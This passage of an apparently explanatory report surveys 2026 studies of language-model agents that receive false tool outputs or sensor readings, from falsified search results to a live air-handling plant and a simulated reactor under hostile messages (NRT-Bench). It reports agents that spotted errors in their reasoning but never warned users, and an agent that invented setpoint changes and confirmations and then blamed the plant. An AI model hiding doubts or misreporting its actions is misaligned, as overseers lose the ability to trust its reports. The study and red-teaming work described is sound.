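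The reactor procedures need more adaptation. A program can check the six functions in order and apply the conditions for stopping the emergency water. But some steps require a worker to read a gauge or turn a valve by hand, and a licensed person must approve any use of the exception for unforeseen emergencies.

An open-ended exception is the hardest part of a rule to entrust to an AI operator. The collision rule excuses a pilot from following a command if doing so "would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". An AI that can argue plausibly for almost any action could also argue for using this exception, and nobody would have time to check its argument. Designers could limit the AI to a closed list of exceptions, such as ICAO's stall, windshear and ground warnings, which all come from instruments that software can read directly. The AI would then sometimes have to follow a command when departing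 from it would have been better.

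## What language-model agents do when a tool's output is wrong

Fixed rules cover only the incidents that someone foresaw. In other incidents, an AI operator built on a language model has to judge whether to believe what its tools return. Several research groups tested this judgment in 2026, most of them by giving agents false or unreliable information and recording what they did with it. The agents answered questions, summarized documents, did arithmetic or made choices in invented scenarios. None of the tests was an industrial incident, and mistakes caused no damage. The results can show habits that such an agent might bring to a plant, but not how often it would fail there.

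### Falsified search results, summaries and calculations

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 language models three tools and falsified the tools' outputs. The agents answered 418 factual questions using a web search and solved 300 arithmetic problems using a code executor, which runs programs the agent writes. They also summarized documents using a sub-agent, a second language model that was supposed to read each document and report back.

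Another language model rewrote the web search results to give a plausible wrong answer. An agent asked who the German chancellor was, for example, would find results naming Olaf Scholz, who had already left office. The researchers replaced one main claim in each of the sub-agent's summaries with a false one. They multiplied or divided every number from the code executor by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the problems they also reversed its sign.

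The adoption rate is how often an agent that received false content used it in its final answer. Adopting a false answer isn't always poor judgment, because agents search the web to learn things they don't know. Yang and colleagues therefore calculated the override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
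|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models differed widely around these averages. Muse Glimmer and GPT-5.4 nano each solved about 93 percent of the arithmetic problems without a tool. With the falsified executor, Muse Glimmer adopted the wrong number 5 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 nano 60 percent.

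An agent might have good reason to prefer a search result to its own memory when a fact could have changed since the model's training ended. But the override rate was still 54 percent for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that the dog Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading the false results, several named Albert II, a monkey that flew on a rocket in 1949 without reaching orbit.

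The agents rejected many errors that were easy to see. When the search results gave an answer taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, the agents adopted it only 12.6 percent of the time. They adopted made-up names and absurd numbers 36.9 percent of the time. In arithmetic, they adopted 56 percent of wrong numbers with the right sign but only 15 percent of those with the wrong sign. A faulty instrument usually gives a number with the right sign and unit, so its errors would be among the harder ones for these agents to catch.

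The test was severe in that the search results that addressed the question all gave the same wrong answer, and further searches repeated it, as in a common-cause failure. The only conflicting information was in the model's memory. The test therefore can't show how well an agent would choose between a false source and a true one.

Repeating a calculation didn't help either, because the error factor stayed the same within each problem. An agent could have exposed the fault by giving the executor a calculation with a known answer. With a factor of 1.5, for example, 2 + 2 would have come back as 6. The instructions also told the agents to use the tool to solve the problem, so some may have reported its output because they were following instructions rather than because they treated it as reliable.

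Yang and colleagues then tried more realistic tasks. False calculations overrode 21 percent of correct answers to math word problems, and false search results overrode 47 percent of correct answers to questions that need several searches. False reports on long documents overrode 92 percent, but many of those answers were probably guesses, because the questions had four options and the models got only 40 percent right without the report. When agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, falsifying both outputs cut their accuracy from over 98 percent to between 20 and 26 percent.

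Most of the 14 models are small or cheap, so four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, were also tested on 90 of the search questions. They adopted the false answer 49 to 59 percent of the time, with override rates of 33 to 40 percent. The override rates are rough because the sample was small and each model answered only once without the tool. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95 percent confidence interval is 14 to 55 percent.

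### Stating the right answer and reporting the wrong one

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so it can be checked for signs that they noticed the error. In 355 runs, the model Qwen3-30B-Think gave the executor's wrong number as its final answer. Its reasoning included a mention of a problem with the output in 312 of these runs and contained the correct value in 259, yet it never warned the user. A larger version, Qwen3-235B-Think, gave the wrong number as its final answer in 173 runs. Its reasoning included a mention of a problem in 166 of these and contained the correct value in 111, but it warned the user in only 12.

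In most of these runs, the model had noticed that something was wrong and had the right number available, but didn't act on either. Nearly all the models also called the executor more often when its output was false, which suggests they had doubts too. Yet across both search and arithmetic, only 4.2 percent of the final answers with false content included a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which gave one in about half of its search answers. Without it, the figure is 1.5 percent.

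The evidence from the reasoning traces has some limits. A language model labeled the traces, and its labels matched the human majority on 88 percent of a sample of search traces. It tended to find conflicts that people didn't, and it counted remarks about rounding or formatting as signs of a problem. For the GPT and Gemini models, the companies release only summaries of the reasoning. The GPT summaries mentioned problems much less often, which could be because the models noticed fewer problems or because the summaries left them out. A model's written reasoning also may not be what determined its answer.

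A supervisor who saw only the final report from an agent like Qwen3-30B-Think would not know that the agent's reasoning included doubts about the tool's output. Those doubts would be in the log, and a person or an automated monitor would have to read it to find them.

### Attempts to make agents more skeptical

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the agent's prompt. Yang and colleagues tried three on six of the models. In "Compare", they told the agent to check the output against what it already knew and the constraints of the task. In "Verify", they told it to make a different kind of check if the output conflicted with these. In "Disclose", they told it to report any conflict to the user. The table shows the change from the original prompt in percentage points. Accuracy is how often the agent was right when the tool was working.

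| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | Adoption −5.3, accuracy −3.3 | Adoption −9.8, accuracy −4.5 | Adoption −9.0, accuracy +0.2 |
| Verify | Adoption −4.0, accuracy −0.1 | Adoption −4.0, accuracy +1.8 | Adoption −9.8, accuracy +0.1 |
| Disclose | Adoption −2.9, accuracy −0.9 | Adoption −1.0, accuracy −1.8 | Adoption −1.6, accuracy +0.1 |

"Verify" looks like the best of these instructions, because "compare" also made agents reject correct search results and summaries. But agents told to verify still adopted 70 percent of the false search answers. "Verify" cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of wrong calculations from 60 to 31 percent and didn't change Gemma 4 31B's. The follow-up searches also returned falsified results, so an operator with an independent second gauge might benefit more from the same instruction.

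Tool providers could instead label their outputs. When every search result was labeled "low reliability" and the prompt told agents to consider the label, adoption fell by only about 4 percentage points. With a numerical reliability rating of 0.10, adoption was still 72 percent. The agents had no better-rated results to use, but they could have relied on their own knowledge and mostly didn't. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no measurable effect.

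Further training helped little in these trials. The most promising method showed a model pairs of responses to the same false output and rewarded it for preferring the one that resisted. This lowered the rate at which three models adopted false outputs by 1 to 5 points, and only the largest reduction is clearly more than chance. Training on examples of successful runs raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by 12 points and cut its accuracy when the tool was correct by 11. These training sets had only a few hundred examples, so a much larger effort might still work.

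The researchers also examined the numbers that three of the models compute while processing text. Using these numbers, a simple classifier could classify the executor's output as correct or incorrect almost perfectly, even in runs where the model accepted a false output. The classifier may have learned features that only this kind of falsification produces. Still, the numbers evidently contained information about the fault that the models didn't use.

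Yang and colleagues tried to use this by nudging the models' internal numbers toward the pattern typical of false outputs. At a low setting, Qwen3-30B's adoption of false outputs fell from 58 to 45 percent and its accuracy with them rose from 23 to 29 percent, while its accuracy with correct outputs did not fall. At four times that strength, its accuracy with correct outputs fell from 100 to 10 percent. In the other two models, the nudge made wrong answers somewhat rarer but increased right answers by about a percentage point at most, and Gemma's accuracy with false outputs fell.

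### When a misleading tool is worse than none

A tool that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having, and Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured when it stops being so in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They ran the same agents with the same prompts and changed only whether the tool returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. In the main test, the misleading evidence was paragraphs from the wrong pages.

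The table gives some of the results, scored from 0 to 100. For the multi-step questions, the score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. For the other tasks, it is the percentage correct.

| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
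| Checking factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Math with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

The last column follows from the other three. If the tool misleads on a share q of the tasks and the agent can't tell which, its average score is

(1 − q) × score with correct evidence + q × score with misleading evidence

This is higher than the score with no evidence only if

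q < (correct − none) / (correct − misleading)

For Qwen2.5-7B on the multi-step questions, the limit is 22.5 / 40.1, or 56 percent. GPT-4o does much better than Qwen2.5-7B without the tool, so the tool can help it less, and its limit is 21 percent.

Few tools are wrong that often, so the agent should normally keep using them. An incident is different because a broken sensor tends to stay broken. Until it is fixed, every question that depends on it falls in the "misleading evidence" column, and the agent would do better without the sensor.

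The damage depended on whether the false evidence continued. When Qwen2.5-7B received a misleading result first but could get correct ones later, it scored 39.1, well above its score with no evidence. GPT-4o was also fairly robust to a single misleading result at the start. Wrong evidence on the right topic led to a score of 9.5, and did nearly as much harm as the paragraphs from the wrong pages.

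These scores don't distinguish between an agent that confidently gave a false answer and one that gave up. At a plant, that difference could matter a lot, because an agent that admits it doesn't know can hand the decision to someone else.

Telling the agents to be skeptical brought only modest gains. Having them repeat the query often left them with only their own unaided answer, so the benefit of rejecting bad evidence depended on how good that answer was. An AI operator can't recall a tank's current pressure from its training, so once it rejects a gauge reading, it needs another instrument or a safe state to fall back on.

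Predicting failure early may be easier. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from the first tool call alone whether a run would fail, using features such as how many words the question shared with the result. Given one failed run and one successful run, the model rated the failed run as riskier about 80 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 85 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

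### Whether larger models defer less

Yang and colleagues tested larger and smaller versions of several models. In 13 of the 15 comparisons across the three tools, the larger version had the lower adoption rate. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) reported instead that stronger models defer to a tool more.

The tool was a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by how they link to one another. It sorted scientific papers into 40 subject areas using the citations between them. It was often wrong, though nobody had falsified its output. The agents used four versions of the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

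The smallest version rarely managed to call the tool. The agent's answer matched the tool's about 60 percent of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 97 percent at 3 billion and 98 percent at 7 billion. On a second collection, of Wikipedia articles on computer science, the largest version's answer matched the tool's 96 to 100 percent of the time.

Nearly all of this increase happened between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, probably because the larger models were better at using the tool, not because they trusted it more. When the 1.5-billion version departed from the tool's output, it usually did worse than the tool, which suggests it was failing to use the output properly. Yang and colleagues mostly compared models of 12 billion parameters or more. These can all use a tool, and the larger ones know more, so they have more knowledge to check a false output against. The two results are compatible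 if deference rises as models learn to use tools and falls as they learn enough to contradict them, but no one has tested a single family of models across the whole range of sizes.

Deferring to the graph network was also mostly the right choice in this test. Without a tool, the largest version was right on 16 to 42 percent of papers, depending on how similar the papers were to their neighbors in the citation network. The graph network was right on 30 to 71 percent.

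The agent's clearer failing was not checking the tool's label. The tool also provided a score meant to flag papers it had likely mislabeled, and the agent could make up to six calls per paper. In 83 percent of cases, the agent made one call, took the label and never looked at the score.

Wang and Vemuri estimated how much accuracy the agent lost by deferring to its tool. They took its answers along with those of an agent with no tool and an agent that could look up the neighbors' subject areas. Choosing a correct answer whenever any of the three agents gave one would have scored 12 to 22 percentage points higher than the deferring agent. This gap overstates the loss, because the deferring agent did not have the lookup tool and one of three answers will sometimes be right by luck.

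They also looked for a rule for when to distrust the network. One based on how uniform a paper's neighbors were raised accuracy from 71 to 83 percent on papers similar to their neighbors, but lowered it elsewhere and brought no overall gain. Their best method used four signals, including the network's own confidence, and recovered at most about a third of the possible improvement. An agent can't judge how much to trust a reading if nothing it can observe shows when the reading is bad.

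### Believing a person over the sensors

A person's message can also conflict with a tool's output. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, six models adopted a wrong number 40 percent of the time when it came from the code executor, but less than 2 percent of the time when a user stated it. The two set-ups also differed in whether the agent had access to the tool, but the results suggest that models may rely on tools more than on people.

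Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, found the opposite. They gave models 14 motion measurements, of the kind a phone or smartwatch records, along with a user's claim about what they were doing. For example, the measurements might fit walking while the user claimed to be sitting at a desk. The model had to choose among four activities. Four models of 4 to 35 billion parameters each faced 144 such conflicts, for a total of 576.

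The models chose the activity that fit the sensor readings in at most 1.6 percent of cases and the one that fit the user's claim in 90 to 100 percent. The largest model did no better than the smallest, but this is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because the largest uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time.

The results varied with the form of the sensor data. With smart-home logs, which contain readable words such as "Kitchen", the models followed the sensors in 8 to 38 percent of cases. With health data that included labels and the person's normal values, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a usual 65, they followed the user in only 0 to 15 percent of cases, but they didn't reliably follow the sensors either. In 83 percent of the health cases, one model chose an answer that neither source supported.

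Format matters because a language model learns from text. The model can get the answer "sitting" directly from a sentence like "I'm sitting at my desk", but not from a line like "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801", because few texts connect such numbers to an activity. It may also split the number into pieces that make its size hard to recognize.

Zhang and colleagues measured this inside the models. Adding a piece of information to the prompt changes the model's internal state, but only part of that change can affect which answer it picks. They calculated

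context integration ratio = size of the part that can affect the answer / size of the whole relevant change

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 internal dimensions, the motion data scored 0.027 and the user's claim scored 0.067. With four possible answers, a change in a random direction would score about 0.03 in a model with that many dimensions. The motion data changed the model's internal state, but had no more bearing on the answer than random noise would.

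This suggests that the models couldn't read the sensor data at all, which is a different problem from distrusting it. One of the remedies supports this interpretation. When the researchers weakened the effect of the user's claim in certain layers of two models, accuracy on the motion data rose from between 0 and 1.6 percent to between 22 and 28 percent. Guessing among the four options would get 25 percent, so the models were apparently just guessing once they stopped following the user. Rewriting the numbers as a description in words raised Llama's accuracy from 4.0 to 15.5 percent, so better wording alone didn't solve the problem.

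Following the user was wrong in every case because the researchers generated sensor data to fit a chosen activity and then paired it with a false claim. In a real plant, a worker who reports that a valve is open may be right while the panel shows it closed. The test shows that these models gave the sensor data no weight, and an operator that did the same would fail whichever source was right. Anyone who connects instruments to such a model should first check that it can interpret each reading when nothing contradicts it.

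### Unused evidence in long runs

Most of these experiments involve one question and a few tool calls, while an AI operator might work for hours. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied records of longer tasks in which several agents worked together and failed. In 68 of 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure occurred. The agents acted on this evidence in 7 of those runs. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

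Every run in the sample had failed, so 7 out of 68 doesn't mean that agents use contrary evidence only 10 percent of the time. Suppose 1,000 runs contain an error and evidence against it, and the agents use the evidence to fix the error in 900. A study of the other 100 would find almost no agents using the evidence, despite the 90 percent rate overall. To measure the real rate, a study would have to include the runs that succeeded.

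The choice of failed runs was less of a problem. Two public collections contained 203 of them, and Wang and colleagues finished 96, leaving 95 after one turned out to have a correct answer. They began with 20 of varying length and continued in batches balanced by the amount of text. They didn't pick runs for what happened in them, though the sample isn't random. Many of the runs were short. The median was 9 steps in the larger group, which makes up 59 of the 95.

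A language model also did all the annotation, and no one has yet measured how well people agree with it. The only outside check compares its labels with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. The model placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59 percent of those runs, though the two labels are defined slightly differently.

The agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the lead agent noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop. Restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it.

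Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74 percent of the runs, and that checking beliefs against the outside world before acting could have caught it in 43 percent. They didn't rerun the tasks with these controls, so their results don't show how often either control would have prevented the failure.

They also found false readings that came from the program running the agents. In 26 of 58 longer runs in one collection, the model supplier's content filter stopped the lead agent. In 25 of those 26, the program then printed a "final answer" that none of the agents had given. Anyone relying on it would have been misled about what the agents had concluded, much as the Three Mile Island crew was misled by a light that showed only the command sent to a valve, not the valve's position.

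### Choices with stated odds

In the experiments above, the agents had no reliable information about how often a tool was wrong. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which the prompt tells a model how its unreliable partner behaves and the penalty for each action and each failure. The model has to decide three times whether to rely on the partner, check its work, help it or do something else. Chu and Huang can therefore calculate the best choice exactly, including the value of what the model would learn for later decisions.

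Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9 percent of the scenarios. The weakest, Qwen3.8 27B, got about 81 percent of the individual decisions right, but got all three right in only 56.5 percent of the scenarios.

The models often bought tests that weren't worth the price. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was something other than testing the partner, but the seven models bought a test in 108 of 224 cases. In 61 of those 108, no test result could have led to a better decision. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26.

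In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 but reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Six of the seven models ran it anyway, and only GPT-5.6 Sol skipped it. Some models also made the opposite mistake, skipping tests that would have saved more than they cost.

The models were better at noticing evidence than at responding in proportion. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in how the partner had behaved or in the rules behind its behavior. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash always changed their choice between the two histories when they should have, and kept it when they should have. But they got both choices right in 97, 86 and 94 percent of the pairs, respectively. In a scenario about contracts, for example, the cheapest choice was to keep the basic contract after a success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Claude Sonnet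 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

The results suggest that the better models can judge whether a check is worth its cost when they are given the odds and the costs. In real incidents, an agent rarely has either, so it must first suspect that a tool could be wrong and then estimate how likely that is. The falsified search results show that models can do this badly. Claude Sonnet 5, which was tested in both experiments, bought nearly every unnecessary test when the prompt listed testing as an option with a price, but adopted more than half of the false search answers when nothing prompted it to question them. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but they show that the same model can check too much in one setting and too little in another.

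Attaching a probability to a reading isn't enough, as the search results labeled with a reliability of 0.10 showed. The scenarios also spelled out the available actions and the consequences of being wrong, which the search questions did not. For 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far, so the models only had to choose an action. This corrected some mistakes and caused new ones. Engineers who supply an AI operator with good probabilities would still need to test what it does with them.

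## AI agents tested on plants and networks

The agents in those experiments answered questions and made hypothetical choices. Other researchers have let agents watch or run real or simulated equipment, where acting on a wrong reading can cause damage. The most direct test of a wrong reading used a simulated timber kiln.

### A kiln with a drifting humidity sensor

RISE, a Swedish research institute, built a simulated sawmill and had AI agents supervise its kiln. According to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, the agents monitored the kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. A humidity sensor gradually began to give wrong values, and none of the models identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

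The magazine doesn't explain how the damage happened, but a drifting humidity sensor is a likely cause. A kiln dries timber with warm air, and the humidity of the air determines how fast. If the air is too dry, the outside of a board shrinks faster than the inside, and the board cracks. Suppose the controls hold the humidity reading at 60 percent while the sensor drifts upward by 1 percentage point a day. After five days the display still shows 60 percent, but the actual humidity is 55 percent.

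Automatic control makes drift even harder to detect because it holds the false humidity reading on target. The fault would show up instead in vents that open wider than usual, a change in the heat the kiln uses, or wood that dries too quickly.

If the humidity sensor was the agents' only source, none of them could have found the fault. If they also had the vent positions and the moisture of the wood, they missed available evidence. Elektroniktidningen doesn't list the instruments. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that an agent's tools limit how good it can be by what they let it see, and how dangerous it can be by what they let it do.

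The magazine also doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so it is hard to calculate a failure rate from the result. If the agents missed the fault in 3 out of 3 runs, their true detection rate could still be as high as 63 percent at 95 percent confidence, compared with about 10 percent if they missed it in 30 out of 30.

RISE wants to help agents by attaching descriptions to industrial data, such as what a sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and the range of reasonable values. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. Such descriptions should prevent an agent from misunderstanding a correct reading. They would help less with drift, because a drifting sensor can give reasonable values for a long time. To catch drift in a humidity sensor, the agent also needs to know which other measurements should change with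 the humidity.

The kiln test is part of OTTO, a project with 11.8 million kronor in funding that runs until April 2029, according to *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), a project page from Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova. Its plans include pilots in real production.

### Live runs on an air-handling plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change settings on a real plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber at the Korea Institute of Energy Research in Daejeon. Several research groups use the plant every day. Its equipment is commercial and includes a chiller, heaters and a rotor that absorbs moisture.

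The agents could read the plant's instruments through tools. They also had a description of the plant, either as a text of about 45,000 characters or through tools that looked up parts of it. In each run an agent could change one setpoint, the target value for the plant's ordinary controls. Every command went through a safety layer, a program that blocked changes outside fixed limits. Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could change or by how much, so the agents had to learn this from blocked commands.

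One of the two tasks concerned the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense. Drier air has a lower dew point.

| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24°C to between −24 and −21°C | Raise the chamber to between 0.3 and 0.9°C above its average over the previous hour |
| Setpoint the agent could change | Humidity, from 3 to 7 percent | Supply-air temperature, from 15 to 21°C |
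| Runs that reached the target band | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Time from the first command to the band | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

A run counted as reaching the band when the 30-minute average of the temperature or dew point entered it. By this measure, 12 of the 14 runs reached the band.

The dew-point task required little of the agent. In one run, it raised the humidity setpoint from 5 to 6 percent and left it there until the end. A fixed rule to raise the setpoint by one percentage point would have done the same, and Joo and Kim did not compare the agent with such a rule or with a human operator.

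The agents may not have caused all of the warming in the temperature task. Joo and Kim report that each degree of increase in supply air temperature eventually warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2°C, with a time constant of about three hours, so only 28 percent of the warming occurs in the first hour. Even if an agent had raised the supply air across the full permitted range of 6 degrees at once, which the safety layer would not have allowed, the chamber would have warmed by at most 6 × 0.2 × 0.28, or about 0.34°C, after an hour. The 30-minute average would have risen by less than 0.3°C after 65 minutes, yet four runs had reached the band by then. Either the chamber responds faster than reported, or it was already warming for other reasons.

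Both failed runs started on weekdays, after other people's experiments had left the chamber warmer than its natural resting temperature, so the chamber was probably cooling. Joo and Kim therefore don't count either run as evidence that the agent couldn't do the task. A few runs with no agent would show how much the chamber changes by itself.

The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Many of the refused commands didn't reflect bad judgment. Eleven were attempts to change the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's own description, should be adjusted together with the supply air. But in one run the agent kept requesting more change after reaching the limit on total change, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

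### Setpoint changes that never happened

The agents' reports were much less reliable than their actions. In one temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but reported five setpoint changes during that time. For four of them, it also gave a value it had supposedly read back from the plant to confirm the change.

Reading a value back is the standard defense against a misleading signal like the valve light at Three Mile Island. Here the agent made up both the command and the confirmation. It then saw twice that the setpoint had not changed, and both times it blamed the plant. The instrument was working and its reading was correct, but the agent explained it away, as the Three Mile Island crew did with the hot drain pipe.

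One possible reason is that a language model continues a text that includes its own earlier responses, so once the agent had written that it changed the setpoint, that sentence became part of the record it was working from. The motion-sensor experiments by Zhang, Qin and Chen suggest that some models use a plain sentence more easily than a number from an instrument, even when the sentence is false.

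False reports of this kind appeared in at least 4 of the 14 runs. A supervisor who relies on the agent's messages would be using these reports as automated readings of the plant, and could not tell from them whether the agent had acted.

Joo and Kim also measured how many of the agents' factual claims had support in the latest prompt or tool outputs. In the dew-point task with lookup tools, 47 to 59 percent of GLM-5.2's claims were unsupported, compared with 4 to 19 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The main difference in the models' behavior was that GPT-5.6 Sol read the plant's instruments in every turn, while GLM-5.2 often described the plant without checking them.

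A claim could be true and still count as unsupported, for example if an agent correctly repeated a reading from ten minutes earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that scored the runs, including its own. The other judge, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked the runs almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), so favoritism is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In two runs with GLM-5.2, the test program put the current readings into every prompt and prompted the agent again whenever it answered without using a tool. The share of unsupported claims fell to between 31 and 38 percent, though these runs were also shorter.

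### Recorded incidents from the same plant

No instrument failed during the live runs. Wrong and misleading readings came up when Joo and Kim, in another part of the study, replayed the plant's records to four models with between 9 billion and about 750 billion parameters. The agents could look at data up to a fixed time but couldn't change anything. They had to interpret the plant's display in five tasks and explain a real incident in the other four.

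Each task had a trap, which was the most plausible mistake to make from the data. In one incident, a unit had stopped twice outside its schedule. The trap was to blame a fault, but the unit's automatic control had stopped it.

The biggest improvement came from giving the agents names and units instead of raw addresses and integers, which raised the share of trials in which they avoided the trap by 55 percentage points. Adding the text description of the plant raised that share further, from 60.5 to 80.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for this second gain was 3 to 38 points.

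Nearly all of the second gain came from three tasks whose answers were in the description. The rate rose by 45 to 70 points on those tasks, and changed by +13 and −3 points on two incidents that the description didn't cover. The agents made good use of the facts they were given about the plant, but those facts did not make them better at diagnosing incidents the description left out.

One of the dew-point sensors at this plant reads too high, and the operators ignore it. The plant's relative humidity sensors become unreliable below about 5 percent, where the plant usually runs. An agent that doesn't know this has no reason to trust one humidity reading more than another.

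One of the incidents began with a humidity reading held at 0 percent, which led to a series of equipment stops. The agents earned full marks for naming the cause when the prompt included the operators' lesson from the incident. They earned a third of the marks after Joo and Kim removed the lesson, even though they could still look up the incident in the operators' journal.

Across this incident and one other, the agents used the search tool in only 4 of 24 trials. When Joo and Kim put the journal entry into the prompt, the scores recovered fully. An agent that can search a plant's fault history may therefore act as if it had none, so the engineers who connect it should have a program retrieve the relevant history automatically. Retrieving the right entry is easy in a replay because the researchers know which one matters, but nobody knows that in a new incident, and the journal and documents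 of this one plant already run to about 1.5 million characters.

A language model scored all these answers. To check it, the first author scored only seven trials and agreed with the model slightly less often than the researchers' standard required. Joo and Kim also wrote the tasks and the description, both for a single plant.

### Impossible readings in a reactor testbed

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an AI adviser at Texas A&M University. The test facility imitates the cooling system of a small reactor, with three loops of piping and four electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. The adviser, a 2024 model called GPT-4o, received 31 measurements along with predictions from a digital twin, a computer simulation of the facility. It had no tools and could not change anything, so it was a decision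 aid rather than an AI operator.

The researchers tested how the agent handled errors by giving it anomalous data, such as negative flow rates and temperatures in the wrong order along a loop. They report that it correctly flagged these readings and warned the operators. They don't say how many readings they altered, how many the agent missed, or how often it flagged valid readings.

These were also the easiest errors to catch. A line of code can reject a negative flow rate or compare temperatures along a pipe. Believable errors are harder to catch, such as a flow meter that reads 5 percent low or a temperature reading that stays at its last good value. The agents that Yang, Song and colleagues tested were much worse at catching these than obvious errors.

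In the one full exchange that Lim and colleagues print, the prompt gives the heaters' voltage as 35.78 volts, their current as 0.72 amperes and their power as 0.00 kilowatts. These readings are slightly inconsistent, because voltage times current is about 26 watts, which should appear as 0.03 kilowatts. The cause may be harmless, such as an offset in an idle sensor, but the adviser's answer doesn't mention the mismatch.

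The adviser also compared readings from the idle facility with the twin's predictions for a planned increase in power. It concluded that the loops were colder than expected, "indicating insufficient heat generation." They were colder only because nobody had turned the power up yet. In an incident, a crew that trusted this diagnosis might look for a heater fault that didn't exist.

A digital twin's predictions are calculated values, and they can also be wrong. In this case, the twin predicted that the heaters would need 5.33 kilowatts, but the true figure was 5.00. The adviser repeated 5.33 without comment, and it could hardly have done better because the prompt gave no error range for the prediction.

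### A simulated control room under hostile messages

Someone can also falsify a reading. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests whether a team of five language-model agents, each with its own role, can keep a simulated nuclear plant safe while an adversary tries to mislead them with messages over several turns.

The simulation tracks six critical safety functions, much like the six that Westinghouse reactor crews check in order. A run ends as soon as the plant loses any of them. The scoring is more objective than in many tests of language models because it depends on the state of the simulated plant rather than on another model's judgment of what the agents wrote.

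The researchers replayed the same 149 attack sessions against four leading models. The plant lost a safety function in 8.7 to 12.1 percent of the sessions, or 13 to 18 sessions, depending on the model. With so few failures, the differences between models could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 5 to 14 percent for the best model and about 8 to 18 percent for the worst.

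At least one of the four models failed in a third of the sessions, but they never all failed in the same session. This much overlap is about what chance would produce, although *NRT-Bench* describes the models' weaknesses as nearly disjoint. If each model failed independently in 10 percent of sessions, at least one would fail in 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent, and all four would fail in about one session in 10,000.

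Independent failures still support using one model to check another, because they mean these models don't share an obvious common cause of failure. But the result holds only for a fixed set of attacks. An adversary who knew that two models were checking each other could look for messages that mislead both.

Adding the same set of safeguards, or the same extra agent acting as a safety adviser, made attacks less successful against one model and more successful against another. Engineers therefore can't assume that a safeguard tested with one model will protect a plant that uses a different one. The safeguard could even make that plant more vulnerable.

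The failure rates apply to deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often such a team would mishandle an ordinary broken sensor. That rate may be lower, because an adversary picks messages that are likely to work. But the attack rate isn't a safe upper limit, because a sensor can break in a way that nobody thought to simulate.

### Fault diagnosis in a telecom network

Companies have gone further in using language models in computer and phone networks than in industrial plants, but the evidence from one such network is weak. Vieyra's *LLMs in Network Operations* describes a diagnostic system in the control room of a telecom network. The data cover 132,096 faults up to May 29, 2026. More than a third were in the mobile radio network and another third in the power supply.

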